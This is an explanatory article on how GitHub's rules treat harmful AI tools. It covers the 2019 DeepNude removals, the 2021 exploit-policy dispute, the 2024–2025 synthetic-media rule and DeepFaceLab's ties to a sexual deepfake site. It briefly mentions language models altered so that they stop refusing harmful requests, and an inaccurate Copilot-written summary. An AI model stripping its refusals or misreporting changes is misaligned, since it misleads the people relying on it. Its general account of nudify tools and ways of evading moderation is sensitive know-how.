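# GitHub's rules on harmful AI tools, from DeepNude to deepfake software

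## What did GitHub remove in 2019, and under which rule?

GitHub is a website where programmers store, publish and jointly edit code. It opened in 2008, has belonged to Microsoft since 2018, and had more than 100 million users by the time *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) described how it polices what they post. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change, and some of the code behind sexual deepfakes. These are images or videos made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to be naked or taking part in a sexual act.

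In July 2019 GitHub removed several copies of DeepNude, an app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. GitHub had no rule on deepfake tools at the time, so it relied on its ban on sexually obscene content. It added a rule on the tools themselves only after publishing *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024).

A project on GitHub is stored in a repository, a folder of code and documents that keeps the history of every change. The front page usually shows a README, where the owner explains what the project is for. Tucker and colleagues found a README in about 56% of public repositories in July 2024, excluding forks. A fork is a copy of a repository under another user's account, and programmers routinely make one in order to work on a project.

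Forks are also why removing a repository seldom removes the code. When an owner deletes a public repository, its forks remain and one of them becomes the new parent of the rest, according to GitHub documentation quoted in *What happens to the forks when deleting the original repository?* (ChuckLu, 2021). Tucker and colleagues write that when GitHub disables a repository over a copyright complaint, it disables the forks only after confirming that they contain the disputed material. GitHub cannot remove copies on people's own computers, and anyone who has one can upload it again under a new name.

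### How GitHub moderates code

GitHub's process mostly starts with a complaint. "We do not proactively monitor user-generated content," a GitHub spokesperson told Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, in 2019, adding that the company investigates abuse reports. Later, fuller descriptions of the process agree with this. Automated systems flag some spam, and human reviewers handle the other violations, because judging code takes technical knowledge and some sense of its purpose.

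Mistakenly taking down a widely used repository can also break software whose developers have never heard of the dispute, because programs routinely build on other people's programs. In GitHub's 2021 account of its "developer-first" approach, Abby Vollmer, the company's director of platform policy, concluded that staff should apply "the least restrictive fix", acting against one repository and leaving the rest of the account alone where that is enough.

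GitHub's staff cannot delete a line of someone's code or hide a single file, Tucker and colleagues explain, partly because editing a user's work would imply ownership that GitHub does not have. To disable any part of a repository, they must disable all of it. Short of that, they can put a warning in front of the project, require visitors to log in, stop promoting it, or block it in one country.

Users who lose a repository can appeal or seek reinstatement, and the difference matters for DeepNude. GitHub defines an appeal as a claim that no violation occurred, and users have six months to file one. Reinstatement is for users who accept the decision and will change whatever caused the violation.

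GitHub's practice has sometimes fallen short of this. Its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) promises notice and reasons "whenever possible". Yet in 2025 a developer known as Lyall lost his entire library of widescreen patches for video games and said he was not sure why, according to PC Gamer's *An MVP of ultrawide patches for triple-A games*. Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* describes a developer of software for online investigations whose account vanished from public view while he was still editing a page of research tools. Developers of erotic games and their add-ons made a similar complaint, and 404 Media's *Content Moderation* page lists a report that GitHub had banned or suspended dozens of accounts without explanation. These reports mostly give the users' side, and a few cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, Tucker and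 colleagues themselves describe hiding or suspending whole accounts as GitHub's primary tools, which is hard to reconcile with a strict preference for acting on single repositories.

Waiting for complaints harms the people whose pictures are circulating. On January 1, 2022, hundreds of Muslim women in India found their names and Twitter photos on a fake auction site whose code GitHub hosted. GitHub took it down quickly, but only after an outcry on social media, according to Rest of World's *The anti-Muslim Bulli Bai app is just the latest in GitHub’s list*.

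### DeepNude, from launch to removal

DeepNude became available for Windows and Linux on June 23, 2019. Three days later, Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* brought it to wide attention. The free version put a large watermark over its pictures. The $50 version put only a "FAKE" stamp in the corner, which anyone could crop out.

The software was a generative adversarial network, a kind of image model that improves by competing against itself. Its anonymous creator, known as Alberto, built it on pix2pix, an open-source project from the University of California, Berkeley, and said he had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. It worked only on women. When Motherboard's reporters tried a picture of a man, the program added a vulva. Results varied a good deal, but they were passably realistic with a sharp, well-lit photo of a woman in a bikini. Each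 image took about 30 seconds, while a face-swapped video at the time took hours or days to make.

Alberto told Motherboard that he had asked himself whether the app could hurt someone. He reasoned that Photoshop could already do the same and that somebody else would build it within a year.

DeepNude's site had 545,162 visits in June, by its creators' figures, and most of them probably came in the day after the article was published, according to *The State of Deepfakes*, an audit by the detection company Deeptrace (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). On June 27 the creators took the app offline. They wrote that the probability of misuse was too high, promised refunds and said there would be no further versions, as the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported. They also predicted, correctly, that some copies would circulate.

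The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) found that by July 2, hundreds of users were sharing cracked copies of DeepNude's paid version, some with malware. Programmers had fixed bugs and removed the "FAKE" stamp. One group on the chat service Discord had more than 20,000 members looking for the software. Discord shut down another group, whose operators were asking for $20 a copy, according to Motherboard's *Discord Banned a Server Selling DeepNude*.

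Shutting down the servers had achieved little because the copies in circulation included the trained model and ran entirely on the user's own machine. Without the included model, a new installation had to download 2.1 gigabytes from online storage that the creators had since switched off.

Some programmers had decompiled DeepNude, turning the finished program back into readable code, while others had studied how it worked and written their own versions. The Register found both kinds of code on GitHub. *DeepNude is back*, a post on the blog of the networking company Cisco, argued that this was worse than the original app because the code was free and anyone could retrain it on a larger set of nude photos to get better fakes.

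On July 9 Motherboard reported that GitHub had removed multiple repositories derived from DeepNude, but didn't say how many. On July 15, however, Tardáguila (2019), writing for the journalism institute Poynter, found the code still easy to get. A day later Alptraum (2019) noted in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* that open-source copies had reappeared on GitHub itself. Versions were apparently still on GitHub in the autumn, according to Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs*.

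### Did GitHub remove the creators' own upload?

The repositories GitHub removed probably included one run by DeepNude's creator, though the evidence is thin. Harin (2019), in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, reported this two days after the removals and wrote that the DeepNude team had put the app's "core algorithm" on GitHub. The article appeared on a minor technology site and gives no source for this.

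Motherboard's reporting is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. It quoted the READMEs of two removed repositories. One described an "open-source reimplementation of DeepNude based on reverse-engineering the original", so it was clearly someone else's work. The other read, "This repo contains only the core algorithm, not the user interface." Either the creators or someone who had decompiled the app could have written that. Motherboard said only that "at least one" of the codebases was a knock-off, so one of the others may have been the original. GitHub didn't identify any repository or owner in its published statement.

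Thalen (2019), in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*, attributed the uploads to users who had downloaded the app and built their own versions. If the creators did publish their code, they broke their June 27 promise within two weeks. That would be consistent with their later conduct. Ajder and colleagues found that the creators put DeepNude up for sale for $30,000 on July 19 and that an anonymous buyer bought it.

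### A rule about pictures, applied to code

A GitHub spokesperson told Motherboard that the company had "disabled the project" for breaking its acceptable use policy, the part of its terms that governs what users may post. The spokesperson explained, "We do not condone using GitHub for posting sexually obscene content". As quoted, the statement did not mention consent, deepfakes or the women in the photos.

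The "Sexually Obscene" section of the 2019 Community Guidelines began, "Don't post content that is pornographic." It allowed non-pornographic sexual content that was part of a project or served education or art, and it banned obscene sexual content and the sexualization of minors. Such a rule suits decisions about whether a picture or a text may stay up. But a DeepNude repository held code, which generated the nude later, on a user's machine, from a photo that GitHub never saw.

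It is unclear how the code broke the rule. The repositories may have displayed explicit samples of the software's output, which would have been a straightforward violation, but neither GitHub's statement nor Motherboard's article mentions any. Tardáguila wrote, citing Vice, that GitHub objected to the code and to the results people got from it, but the statement Motherboard printed does not go that far.

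Alternatively, GitHub may have treated the code as obscene because of what it produced. The wording of the guidelines gives this some support. They did not forbid "all code and content related to sexuality", which implies that some code could be forbidden, but they included no test for deciding which. Pix2pix, the research project underneath DeepNude, can turn an outline of a cat into a picture of a cat, and it can evidently also produce nudes once somebody trains it on them. Banning all code capable of making pornography would therefore have meant removing pix2pix too, along with a good deal of other image software. GitHub could instead have banned only code built for pornography, but the rule included no way for reviewers to establish what code was built for.

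The owner of a nudify tool, as software like DeepNude came to be called, could remove the sample images and write a dry README about "image translation" without changing the code. That would not help the women whose photos were put through the tool. If GitHub's rule covered only what a repository displayed, the revised version would comply, and an owner who had lost a project over explicit samples could offer to delete them and ask for reinstatement. If it covered the code itself, the repository would still be in breach, but neither owners nor reviewers could have learned that from the rule's text.

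The obscenity rule didn't mention consent. It could prohibit sexual software that adults use on pictures of themselves, but allow a tool for digitally undressing strangers if its owner kept obscene content off the page.

The tools that stayed on GitHub fit this reading. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that three months after the removals, most of the world's amateur deepfakes still ran on code from eight GitHub repositories, all of them versions of the face-swapping program that an anonymous Reddit user had released. The two most popular had more than 25,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, between them. People used such tools overwhelmingly for pornography. Of the 14,678 deepfake videos that Ajder and colleagues counted online, 96% were pornographic, and every pornographic one they analyzed showed a woman. GitHub may never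 have reviewed these repositories, since it acts on complaints and may have received none. Face-swapping software also has innocent uses, unlike software that undresses strangers.

GitHub has since rewritten the obscenity rule. The current text begins by prohibiting content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse of another individual", and it lists non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, alongside pornography. This addresses consent for images. "Associated with" might also cover a program, but the examples that follow are photographs, video, animation, drawings, computer-generated images and text, and they do not include software for making them.

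## What do GitHub's rules allow and forbid today?

GitHub forbids projects built or promoted for using AI to make sexual images of someone without consent, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. It permits general-purpose tools, such as ordinary image generators, even though people can use them to make the same images. GitHub has said it modeled this approach on its rule for malware and exploits, which it rewrote in 2021 after a dispute over code for breaking into email servers.

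An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Attackers run exploits, and defenders study them to learn whether their systems are vulnerable. That makes exploits a standard example of dual-use code, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

### The Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws, which became known as ProxyLogon, in its email server software, Exchange. Microsoft released patches, but many organizations still hadn't installed them on March 10, when independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. GitHub took it down within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*. The code didn't run as posted, but three security researchers said it worked after some adjustments.

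GitHub's spokesperson said the company had acted on reports that the code targeted a recently disclosed vulnerability "that is being actively exploited". The rule at the time banned "active" exploits, which could mean either code that attackers were using or any code that worked.

Security professionals disagreed about the removal. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that published exploit code can push organizations to install patches. Other analysts replied that small organizations often can't patch quickly. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who pointed to more than 50,000 unpatched servers and called it reckless to release a ready-made attack. Jang himself said the removal was fine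 and that he had published the code to warn people to patch.

The dispute was sharper because Microsoft owns GitHub and the code threatened Microsoft's customers. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) reported that Microsoft's security team had removed the code, but it gave no source, and both Jang and GitHub's spokesperson attributed the removal to GitHub. By late April GitHub had let Jang and others upload the code again.

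### How the 2021 rule changed under protest

Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, opened a 30-day comment period on April 29, 2021, with *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*. He wanted to separate "actively harmful content" from code hosted for research. GitHub published the draft policy as a pull request, a proposed change to files that others can comment on before someone merges it, putting it into effect.

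The draft made things worse at first. It banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm", and commenters in a thread opened by the GitHub staff account vollmera (2021) asked who would decide what counted as harm. One cited mimikatz, a program that had helped fix weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords but that, the commenter said, "basically every attacker" also used. The draft seemed to forbid it because attackers ran it every day. Another developer wrote that hackers' programs were already downloading his code automatically, which would put him in breach through no act of his own.

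The old rule was hardly better. As one commenter pointed out, taken literally, it would have banned Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing network security, and GitHub plainly wasn't enforcing it that way.

Hanley replied that the draft had "fallen short" of the clarity he wanted. He wrote that GitHub did not "intend or want to adjudicate intent" and would narrow the ban to malware and exploits that directly supported unlawful activity. His example was a repository purposely created to deliver an exploit into a particular victim's systems.

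GitHub revised the draft twice in May and merged it on June 4. Several earlier critics welcomed the result. Tenable, a security company, had asked GitHub to drop any power to restrict dual-use code, arguing that attackers would trade exploits on underground forums while defenders lost access to them. GitHub kept a limited version of that power. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* describes the other main changes: explicit permission for dual-use research, a definition of harm, and a reference to the appeals process.

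### The malware rule now

GitHub bans using its site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". It defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding) or data loss. Direct support includes using GitHub to deliver malicious programs or to run the servers that control them. The ban applies only if the code had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began.

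GitHub otherwise allows research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It asks them to describe dangerous material in the README or the code and to give a contact for complaints, but requires neither. Researchers can't expect the same latitude on npm, GitHub's registry of ready-to-install JavaScript packages, because GitHub treats it as a place for running code rather than studying it.

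GitHub can still restrict dual-use code in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when someone is using GitHub to distribute it in an ongoing attack. It usually does this by putting that copy behind a login. This is a sensible obstacle to malware that fetches files automatically, but does much less to stop a person, who can open an account. GitHub disables or removes the code only as a last resort, makes restrictions temporary where it can, and does not try to purge other copies.

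Under this text, GitHub would probably leave Jang's exploit up, at least at first. In 2021 it acted because attackers were exploiting the vulnerability. Today it would need evidence that an attack campaign was using GitHub to distribute his code. If it had that evidence, it might well remove the code outright, because Jang posted it as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing short pieces of code, and GitHub gives gists as an example of content it cannot put behind a login.

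None of this covers nudify tools, because a fake nude can seriously harm the woman in it without causing downtime or data loss. GitHub needed a separate rule for software like DeepNude.

### Two versions of the AI rule

GitHub staff member jessephus (2024) proposed that rule in pull request 926 on April 18, 2024. GitHub said it was acting then because of concern about AI-generated disinformation in a major election year, and because several high-profile cases of sexual deepfakes had prompted state and federal bills. It merged the rule on May 22. Unlike the malware draft, the text did not change in response to comments. A June 2025 copy of GitHub's site policy repository, where the company keeps its rules, contains the proposed sentence word for word.

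GitHub's current rule comes from pull request 1090, which jessephus (2025) opened on September 16, 2025, and merged on October 23. GitHub had announced the change near the end of a blog post mostly about copyright, and the pull request's thread contains almost no discussion. The table compares the 2024 rule with the current one. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
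|---|---|---|
| Place in the rules | A section of the misinformation policy | A separate policy |
| Projects covered | Those "designed for" a forbidden use, or that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" it "in any way" | The same |
| Technology | "synthetic or manipulated media" | "large language models or any other synthetic or manipulated media tools" |
| Forbidden results | NCII; misinformation and disinformation | NCII; sexual material involving minors; violent extremist propaganda |
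| Method of judging a project | None in the text | Examination "in context", with a list of factors |

The current text corrects a slip in the 2024 wording by referring to tools. The 2024 sentence did not allow projects for using synthetic *media* to create NCII, but a fake nude is itself synthetic media, and software creates it.

It also names large language models, the systems behind chatbots. This matters for the new categories because much of the forbidden material can be plain text. GitHub counts written sexual fantasies about minors as child sexual abuse material, along with drawings and AI-generated content, and its ban on extremist propaganda includes manifestos. A project that sets up a chatbot to write either one would therefore break the AI rule even if it produced no images. GitHub said it added these categories "in accordance with international laws", but didn't name the laws.

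Unlike the 2024 version, the 2025 version of the rule does not cover disinformation tools, such as a program designed to fake a candidate's voice for misleading robocalls. GitHub's misinformation policy has also dropped its clause on tools. It still bars manipulated audio and video likely to mislead people in ways that harm the public interest, so posting a fake recording made with such a program remains a violation.

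GitHub gave no reason for the omission in its announcement or in the pull request. It described the change as a reorganization of existing provisions with added guidance, plus the extension to child abuse and extremist material. A summary in the pull request lists the old section as "moved to dedicated policy", which is true only of the part on NCII. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, wrote that summary, so the summary is poor evidence of what the staff intended.

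GitHub could still remove a disinformation tool despite the omission. Its general Acceptable Use Policies prohibit deceptive information likely to damage election integrity and content that promotes unlawful activity, and the company keeps "full discretion" over enforcement. But a voice-cloning program isn't itself deceptive information, so to remove one on that ground, GitHub would have to stretch a rule about content to cover code, as it may have done with DeepNude.

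### Applying the factors to three projects

GitHub says that its examination of a project could include:

- how the project is configured
- how it is marketed
- what its README and other documentation contain
- which outside sites and resources it links to
- what kind of support its maintainers give
- any other facts that make a forbidden use likely

It assigns no weights to these factors and does not say how many must point the same way.

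Suppose a developer publishes an image generator that draws whatever the user describes, with a README that shows landscapes and cartoon animals and links to research papers. GitHub's rules probably allow it, even though some users will make fake nudes with it. In the thread for GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, the staff member mlinksva said that the rule would not affect Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, or general-purpose tools made to work with it.

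The maintainers' actions could still get the project into trouble. If users kept asking on its discussion pages how to digitally undress a classmate, and the maintainers helped them, the support factor would count against the project even though its code had not changed.

Small add-ons are harder to judge. The commenter who first raised Stable Diffusion noted that people often train an add-on to reproduce a particular person, and anyone can then use it to generate intimate images of that person. An add-on with a neutral description might pass as a general-purpose tool. But if its examples were all lingerie pictures of an actress who hadn't consented, GitHub would have good grounds to remove it.

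A commenter asked about uncensored language models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and mentioned their use for detecting bias and for fiction. Mlinksva answered that the rule would generally not prohibit these models, or code and documentation for making them, when people share them for research. He said it would prohibit any project specifically for generating NCII or, at that time, disinformation. He also conceded that there would be "grey areas".

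The README would matter a lot for this project. Describing how the group removed the refusals and measured the effects would support its claim to be doing research. Boasting that the model will now write anything and listing forbidden things to try could "suggest" those uses, even if nobody had built the model for them. The group would also need to be careful with sample outputs. GitHub permits a minimal amount of extremist material for research or as training data, in a clear educational, documentary or critical context, but its policy on child sexual abuse material has no such exception.

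Finally, suppose someone repackages the image generator from the first example so that, by default, it turns a photo of any clothed woman into a nude. They advertise this on the project page, link to a site where users share the results, and offer help when a picture comes out badly. Both the 2024 and the 2025 rules forbid the project. Almost all of its code may be identical to the permitted generator's, so GitHub has to look at more than the code.

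The owner might add a line telling users to get consent, but that should count for little while the rest of the project encourages them to act without it. He could also delete the advertising and the links, and then GitHub would have to rely mainly on the configuration. If he removed the configuration too, only the general image generator would remain, and GitHub would have no obvious reason to object.

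### Were the commenters right that the rule is vague?

The commenter limdingwen asked how often people must use a tool for sexual deepfakes before GitHub bans it, and what happens if the tool "simply markets itself as something else". Another commenter asked who would judge, and whether kitchen knives should be banned too. Mlinksva's replies in the thread helped with the easy cases, but GitHub did not add them to the rule.

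The 2025 factors are an improvement because owners can now see what reviewers may look at. They also partly answer limdingwen's second question, since a tool's configuration and support can reveal a harmful purpose even when its marketing looks innocent. His first question remains unanswered. "Suggest in any way" is extremely broad, and the rule has no explicit exception for research or general-purpose tools, so their owners must rely on assurances that one staff member gave about an earlier version of the rule.

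Limdingwen proposed acting against the final images and leaving the tools alone. This would accomplish very little on GitHub, because people can use a program like DeepNude without ever uploading the images there.

A rule against every tool capable of making sexual deepfakes would also ban software that people use for harmless projects. In January 2025 a nursing home worker described in the thread how he had used face-swapping software of this kind to put a resident's late husband into scenes from a film. The resident, who was 88, asked him to play the scenes again and again until the headset's battery died.

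Another commenter, ZzZombo, objected that GitHub had refused to remove cheating software for online games, which he considered purely harmful, and asked why it was singling out AI. Jessephus replied that his feedback "has been received" and that GitHub was making no further changes. ZzZombo rightly called this a non-answer.

### Where the AI rule departs from its model

GitHub's staff explained the AI rule by comparing it to the malware rule, which allows research but not projects in use for active attacks. Both rules aim to keep useful code available, but the malware rule depends mainly on whether code is directly supporting an attack, while the AI rule depends on what a project is for and how its owners present it.

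As a result, mimikatz can stay on GitHub although attackers use it constantly, while a nudify tool that nobody has ever run can be removed because of its README. GitHub can act under the AI rule before there is a victim or even one fake image. This makes sense for a tool advertised only for abuse, since proof of harm would come only after someone had been hurt. The rule also requires GitHub to make judgments close to the ones Hanley had hoped to avoid in 2021. Reviewers must decide from outward signs what a project is meant to do, though they don't have to determine what its owner privately intends.

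The remedies differ too. The malware rule sets out steps that start with a login requirement and end in removal. GitHub promised in 2024 to "consider proportionate responses" to abuse of AI tools, but the AI rule lists none. GitHub has sometimes asked for edits first, as when it told the owner of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping project, to remove links to a site that distributed NCII.

The malware rule also lets GitHub temporarily restrict legitimate exploit code that people are abusing on a very large scale, even if its author meant well. The AI rule has no equivalent for a general image generator that thousands of people use to make fake nudes. The first commenter in the 2024 thread predicted that exempting such tools would make the policy "largely ineffective", because Stable Diffusion was already a very common way to make deepfakes.

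## Have the rules made such tools harder to find?

In the 2024 thread on the AI rule, a GitHub staff member predicted that the rule would "significantly limit the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience". Nobody appears to have published the comparable counts of such tools before and after the rule took effect in May 2024 that would be needed to check this. The clearest known result is that a leading face-swapping project on GitHub no longer links to a site for sexual deepfakes, though the project itself stayed online. People can also get fake nudes from websites, messaging bots and downloadable models without using GitHub.

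### DeepFaceLab and the site it linked to

DeepFaceLab is a free program for replacing one person's face in a video with another's. Its main developer goes by iperov. In *DeepFaceLab* (2020), Petrov, Gao and colleagues called it the dominant face-swapping framework and said it could produce cinema-quality results. They included the program's developers, so this was partly advertising, but professionals did use it. The makers of a viral series of fake Tom Cruise videos relied on it, and Disney hired another user after his deepfake of the actor Mark Hamill spread online, according to Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* (2022).

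Unlike DeepNude, DeepFaceLab needs many pictures of the target's face, and its README warns that there is no "make everything ok" button. Beginners therefore needed a guide, and the main one was on the forum of MrDeepFakes, a site for deepfake pornography of people who hadn't agreed to it. Visitors could also pay sellers there to make a video of a person they chose, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

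DeepFaceLab's GitHub page called MrDeepFakes "the biggest NSFW English community" ("not safe for work") and sent users there for the guide, sets of face pictures and technical discussion. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) counted eight such links in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*. Of the thirty YouTube deepfake tutorials they sampled, 17 linked directly to DeepFaceLab or to its sister program for live video. Tutorials that linked to or mentioned these programs had 87% of the sample's views. A viewer whose tutorial linked to DeepFaceLab was two clicks from MrDeepFakes and had few other places to ask for help. On Stack Overflow, a popular site for programming questions, the researchers found only fifteen questions about DeepFaceLab, nine of them unanswered.

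The developers' ties to the site went beyond the links. Vice reported that iperov and another developer, Nikolay Chervoniy, posted on the site's forum, and that Chervoniy had helped users on Telegram who were clearly making non-consensual pornography. Chervoniy told Vice, "How people use that tool is not our responsibility." The online record of the DeepFaceLab paper listed the site's operator, under a pseudonym, as an author. One of the researchers said the operator had contributed by running "a huge forum" about the program.

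### Did DeepFaceLab make 95% of deepfakes?

Campaigners often say that people made more than 95% of deepfake videos with DeepFaceLab. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US group that had put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" of companies two years running, stated this as fact in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. But the figure comes from a boast on DeepFaceLab's own GitHub page. Vice quoted the boast in 2022 and said it couldn't verify it.

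The developers had an obvious interest in a high number. They gave it for videos, but NCOSE applied it to "all deepfakes", which would include still images. The claim also dates from May 2022 at the latest, before the spread of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which can make a fake nude without face-swapping. The YouTube sample and the many creators who credited DeepFaceLab are good evidence that it was very popular, but they don't support a percentage.

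### GitHub's demand and the maintainer's objection

GitHub contacted iperov in May 2024, shortly before the rule took effect. He wrote in the public thread that his repository had "no direct links to intimate content" but would be removed in three days. GitHub's staff answered that they had approached him "in the spirit of cooperation", wanted the project to stay public "with a few modifications", and could give him more time. They said GitHub would from then on expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery.

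iperov replied that his links led only to the forum part of MrDeepFakes. This was a weak defense. The forum included a market for custom deepfakes, and Timmerman and colleagues found that 98.5% of the demand there was for non-consensual pornography.

He made a better point when he wrote that GitHub could still remove the repository a year later under new policies. GitHub did rewrite the rule the following year, and reviewers can now consider the kind of support that maintainers give. Under the new rule, a reviewer who considered Chervoniy's Telegram chats could have done more than ask for the removal of some links.

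He mainly objected that removing projects like his would make developers "go underground", leaving nothing with which to train deepfake detectors. He said he had spent several years on an improved face-replacement method, had meant to publish it, and would now give it only to "VIP customers". If he did, that was a loss for other researchers, since 83 papers had cited the DeepFaceLab paper by 2022, including one from a NATO research center on disinformation. However, GitHub hadn't asked him to withdraw any code, and he could have published the new method without linking to MrDeepFakes.

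Reddit's earlier ban on r/deepfakes, the group where the practice began, gives some idea of what going underground can mean. Reddit closed the group in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. In the 20 months to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the activity on r/deepfakes in its busiest month, according to Timmerman and colleagues. The comparison slightly overstates the ban's effect, because the novelty was at its height that month and the forum figure excludes activity on the site's video pages. Still, the community seems to have become much smaller. It also became more isolated, with many members telling each other that MrDeepFakes was the only place left to learn. GitHub's demand was milder than Reddit's ban, because it left developers a public place to work.

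### What became of the repository

NCOSE announced that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab, and NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* dates the claim to October 11, 2024. A copy of the project page, iperov's *DeepFaceLab*, saved in October 2025 shows that the repository was public, so any removal was temporary. Its owner had archived it on November 13, 2024, making it read-only, and the README no longer mentioned MrDeepFakes.

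The two accounts are compatible if GitHub removed the project only temporarily. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded in July 2024 that the repository had last changed in October 2023, which suggests the links were still there seven weeks after the rule took effect. GitHub may then have disabled the project until iperov edited the page, but there is no direct evidence of this apart from NCOSE's announcement.

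Public work on DeepFaceLab stopped in October 2023, seven months before GitHub asked for anything. This also weakens the argument that GitHub's rule led developers to work on it in private.

Removing the repository for good would have taken a lot of work, with uncertain results, because it had 10,383 forks in July 2024 and its README directed users to copies of the finished program stored outside GitHub. Removing the links was much easier and may have done more good for the effort, because the program was hard to use without the guide. In February 2024, GitHub was among the ten sites that sent the most visitors to MrDeepFakes, according to NCOSE's *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), a letter to the heads of GitHub and Microsoft.

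Any effect of the edit lasted about a year at most, because MrDeepFakes and its forum shut down in May 2025. The site said that a service provider had permanently cut it off and that it had lost data, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

### Counting nudify tools

The only count of nudify tools on GitHub comes from the same letter. NCOSE's researchers found 54 "nudification" repositories in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024, an increase of 26%, though NCOSE gives it as 20%. The letter doesn't explain what the researchers searched for, whether they included forks, or how they distinguished nudify tools from general image editors. The difference is only 14 repositories, so classifying a few of them differently could change the trend considerably. The count also ended three months before the AI rule took effect, so it can't show what the rule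 did.

The letter is more useful as a record of how GitHub handled complaints under the old rules. NCOSE says it reported numerous repositories through GitHub's official form in November 2023, followed up on each report in December, and received only an automated message that a team was investigating. It also found the DeepNude code still on GitHub in February 2024, more than four years after the 2019 removals. If this account is right, GitHub's reliance on complaints had failed even when it received them.

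After the rule took effect, NCOSE said GitHub had removed "several repositories" for generating sexual deepfakes. The group named only DeepFaceLab and didn't repeat its count. NCOSE also claimed credit for the rule, because GitHub proposed it about a week after the group published its 2024 list. The campaign may have helped, but GitHub was also facing proposed laws on sexual deepfakes at the time, and NCOSE says the company never acknowledged its emails.

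The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms, examined the wider supply in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The report doesn't name GitHub. The researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results, and collected links from social media. They checked each site by hand and found 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. By traffic estimates, the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Some charged as little as $1 a picture.

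Most of those visitors did not need GitHub, but the people running the sites may have. ISD found that such services typically run on general-purpose open models such as Stable Diffusion, and GitHub's rule does not ban general-purpose tools. ISD also found that users of Telegram and the message board 4chan follow shared guides to generate images on their own computers with open-source software. Links from 148 Telegram channels, groups and bots led mostly to open-source AI tools and technology news, and less often to commercial nudify sites. ISD did not break these links down by code host. It also could not see into private groups, so its figures probably understate the activity.

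For its report *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026), Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, worked with the American Sunlight Project to search 4chan's technology board for 41 terms connected with AI image-making. The search returned more than 36,000 posts from May 20 to September 8, 2026. GitHub comes first in the report's list of the sites these posts linked to most often.

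That is a reason to think GitHub still matters to people who make fakes at home. But it doesn't measure forbidden tools on GitHub, because the search also caught harmless conversations, and another of the most-linked sites was a database of research papers. Open Measures found that the guides rarely mentioned non-consensual images, although the threads regularly attracted users who wanted to make them. If a guide links to an ordinary image generator on GitHub, the rule probably permits that generator.

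Nobody seems to have tested GitHub's rule by repeating the same searches over time, as ISD did with app stores. In March 2026, ISD's researchers searched the Apple and Google stores using common terms for nudify apps and found many. They repeated the searches in June and found none, which is good evidence that the stores had acted against apps openly sold for that purpose.

### GitHub's own figures

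GitHub knows or could find out how many AI tools it has removed, but its public data don't separate them from other removals. GitHub's *Developer policy update* (2026) announced figures for all of 2025, with clearer charts of abuse-related restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. It gave no totals for any of the three and mentioned no new category for AI.

An earlier version of GitHub's *Transparency Center* listed 8,829 hidden accounts, 182 restricted accounts and 30,371 disabled projects under "Appeals and reinstatements", without stating the year. These figures don't show how many cases involved deepfakes. GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements* defines "abuse" in its data notes as any violation of the Acceptable Use Policies except spam, phishing and malware, so a nudify tool is counted in the same total as an obscene picture or a harassing comment.

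The reinstatement figures wouldn't show GitHub's error rate even if they covered only AI tools, because they count projects GitHub had removed by mistake together with projects restored after the owner fixed a violation.

### Disputed removals

A rule can also make legitimate software harder to find. In the most prominent case, GitHub suspended a very popular browser interface for the image model Stable Diffusion in late 2022, before it had an AI rule. The only account of the reasons comes from NCOSE, which wrote in its letter that the project linked to small add-ons that helped users make sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. GitHub restored the project in early 2023 after the links were gone.

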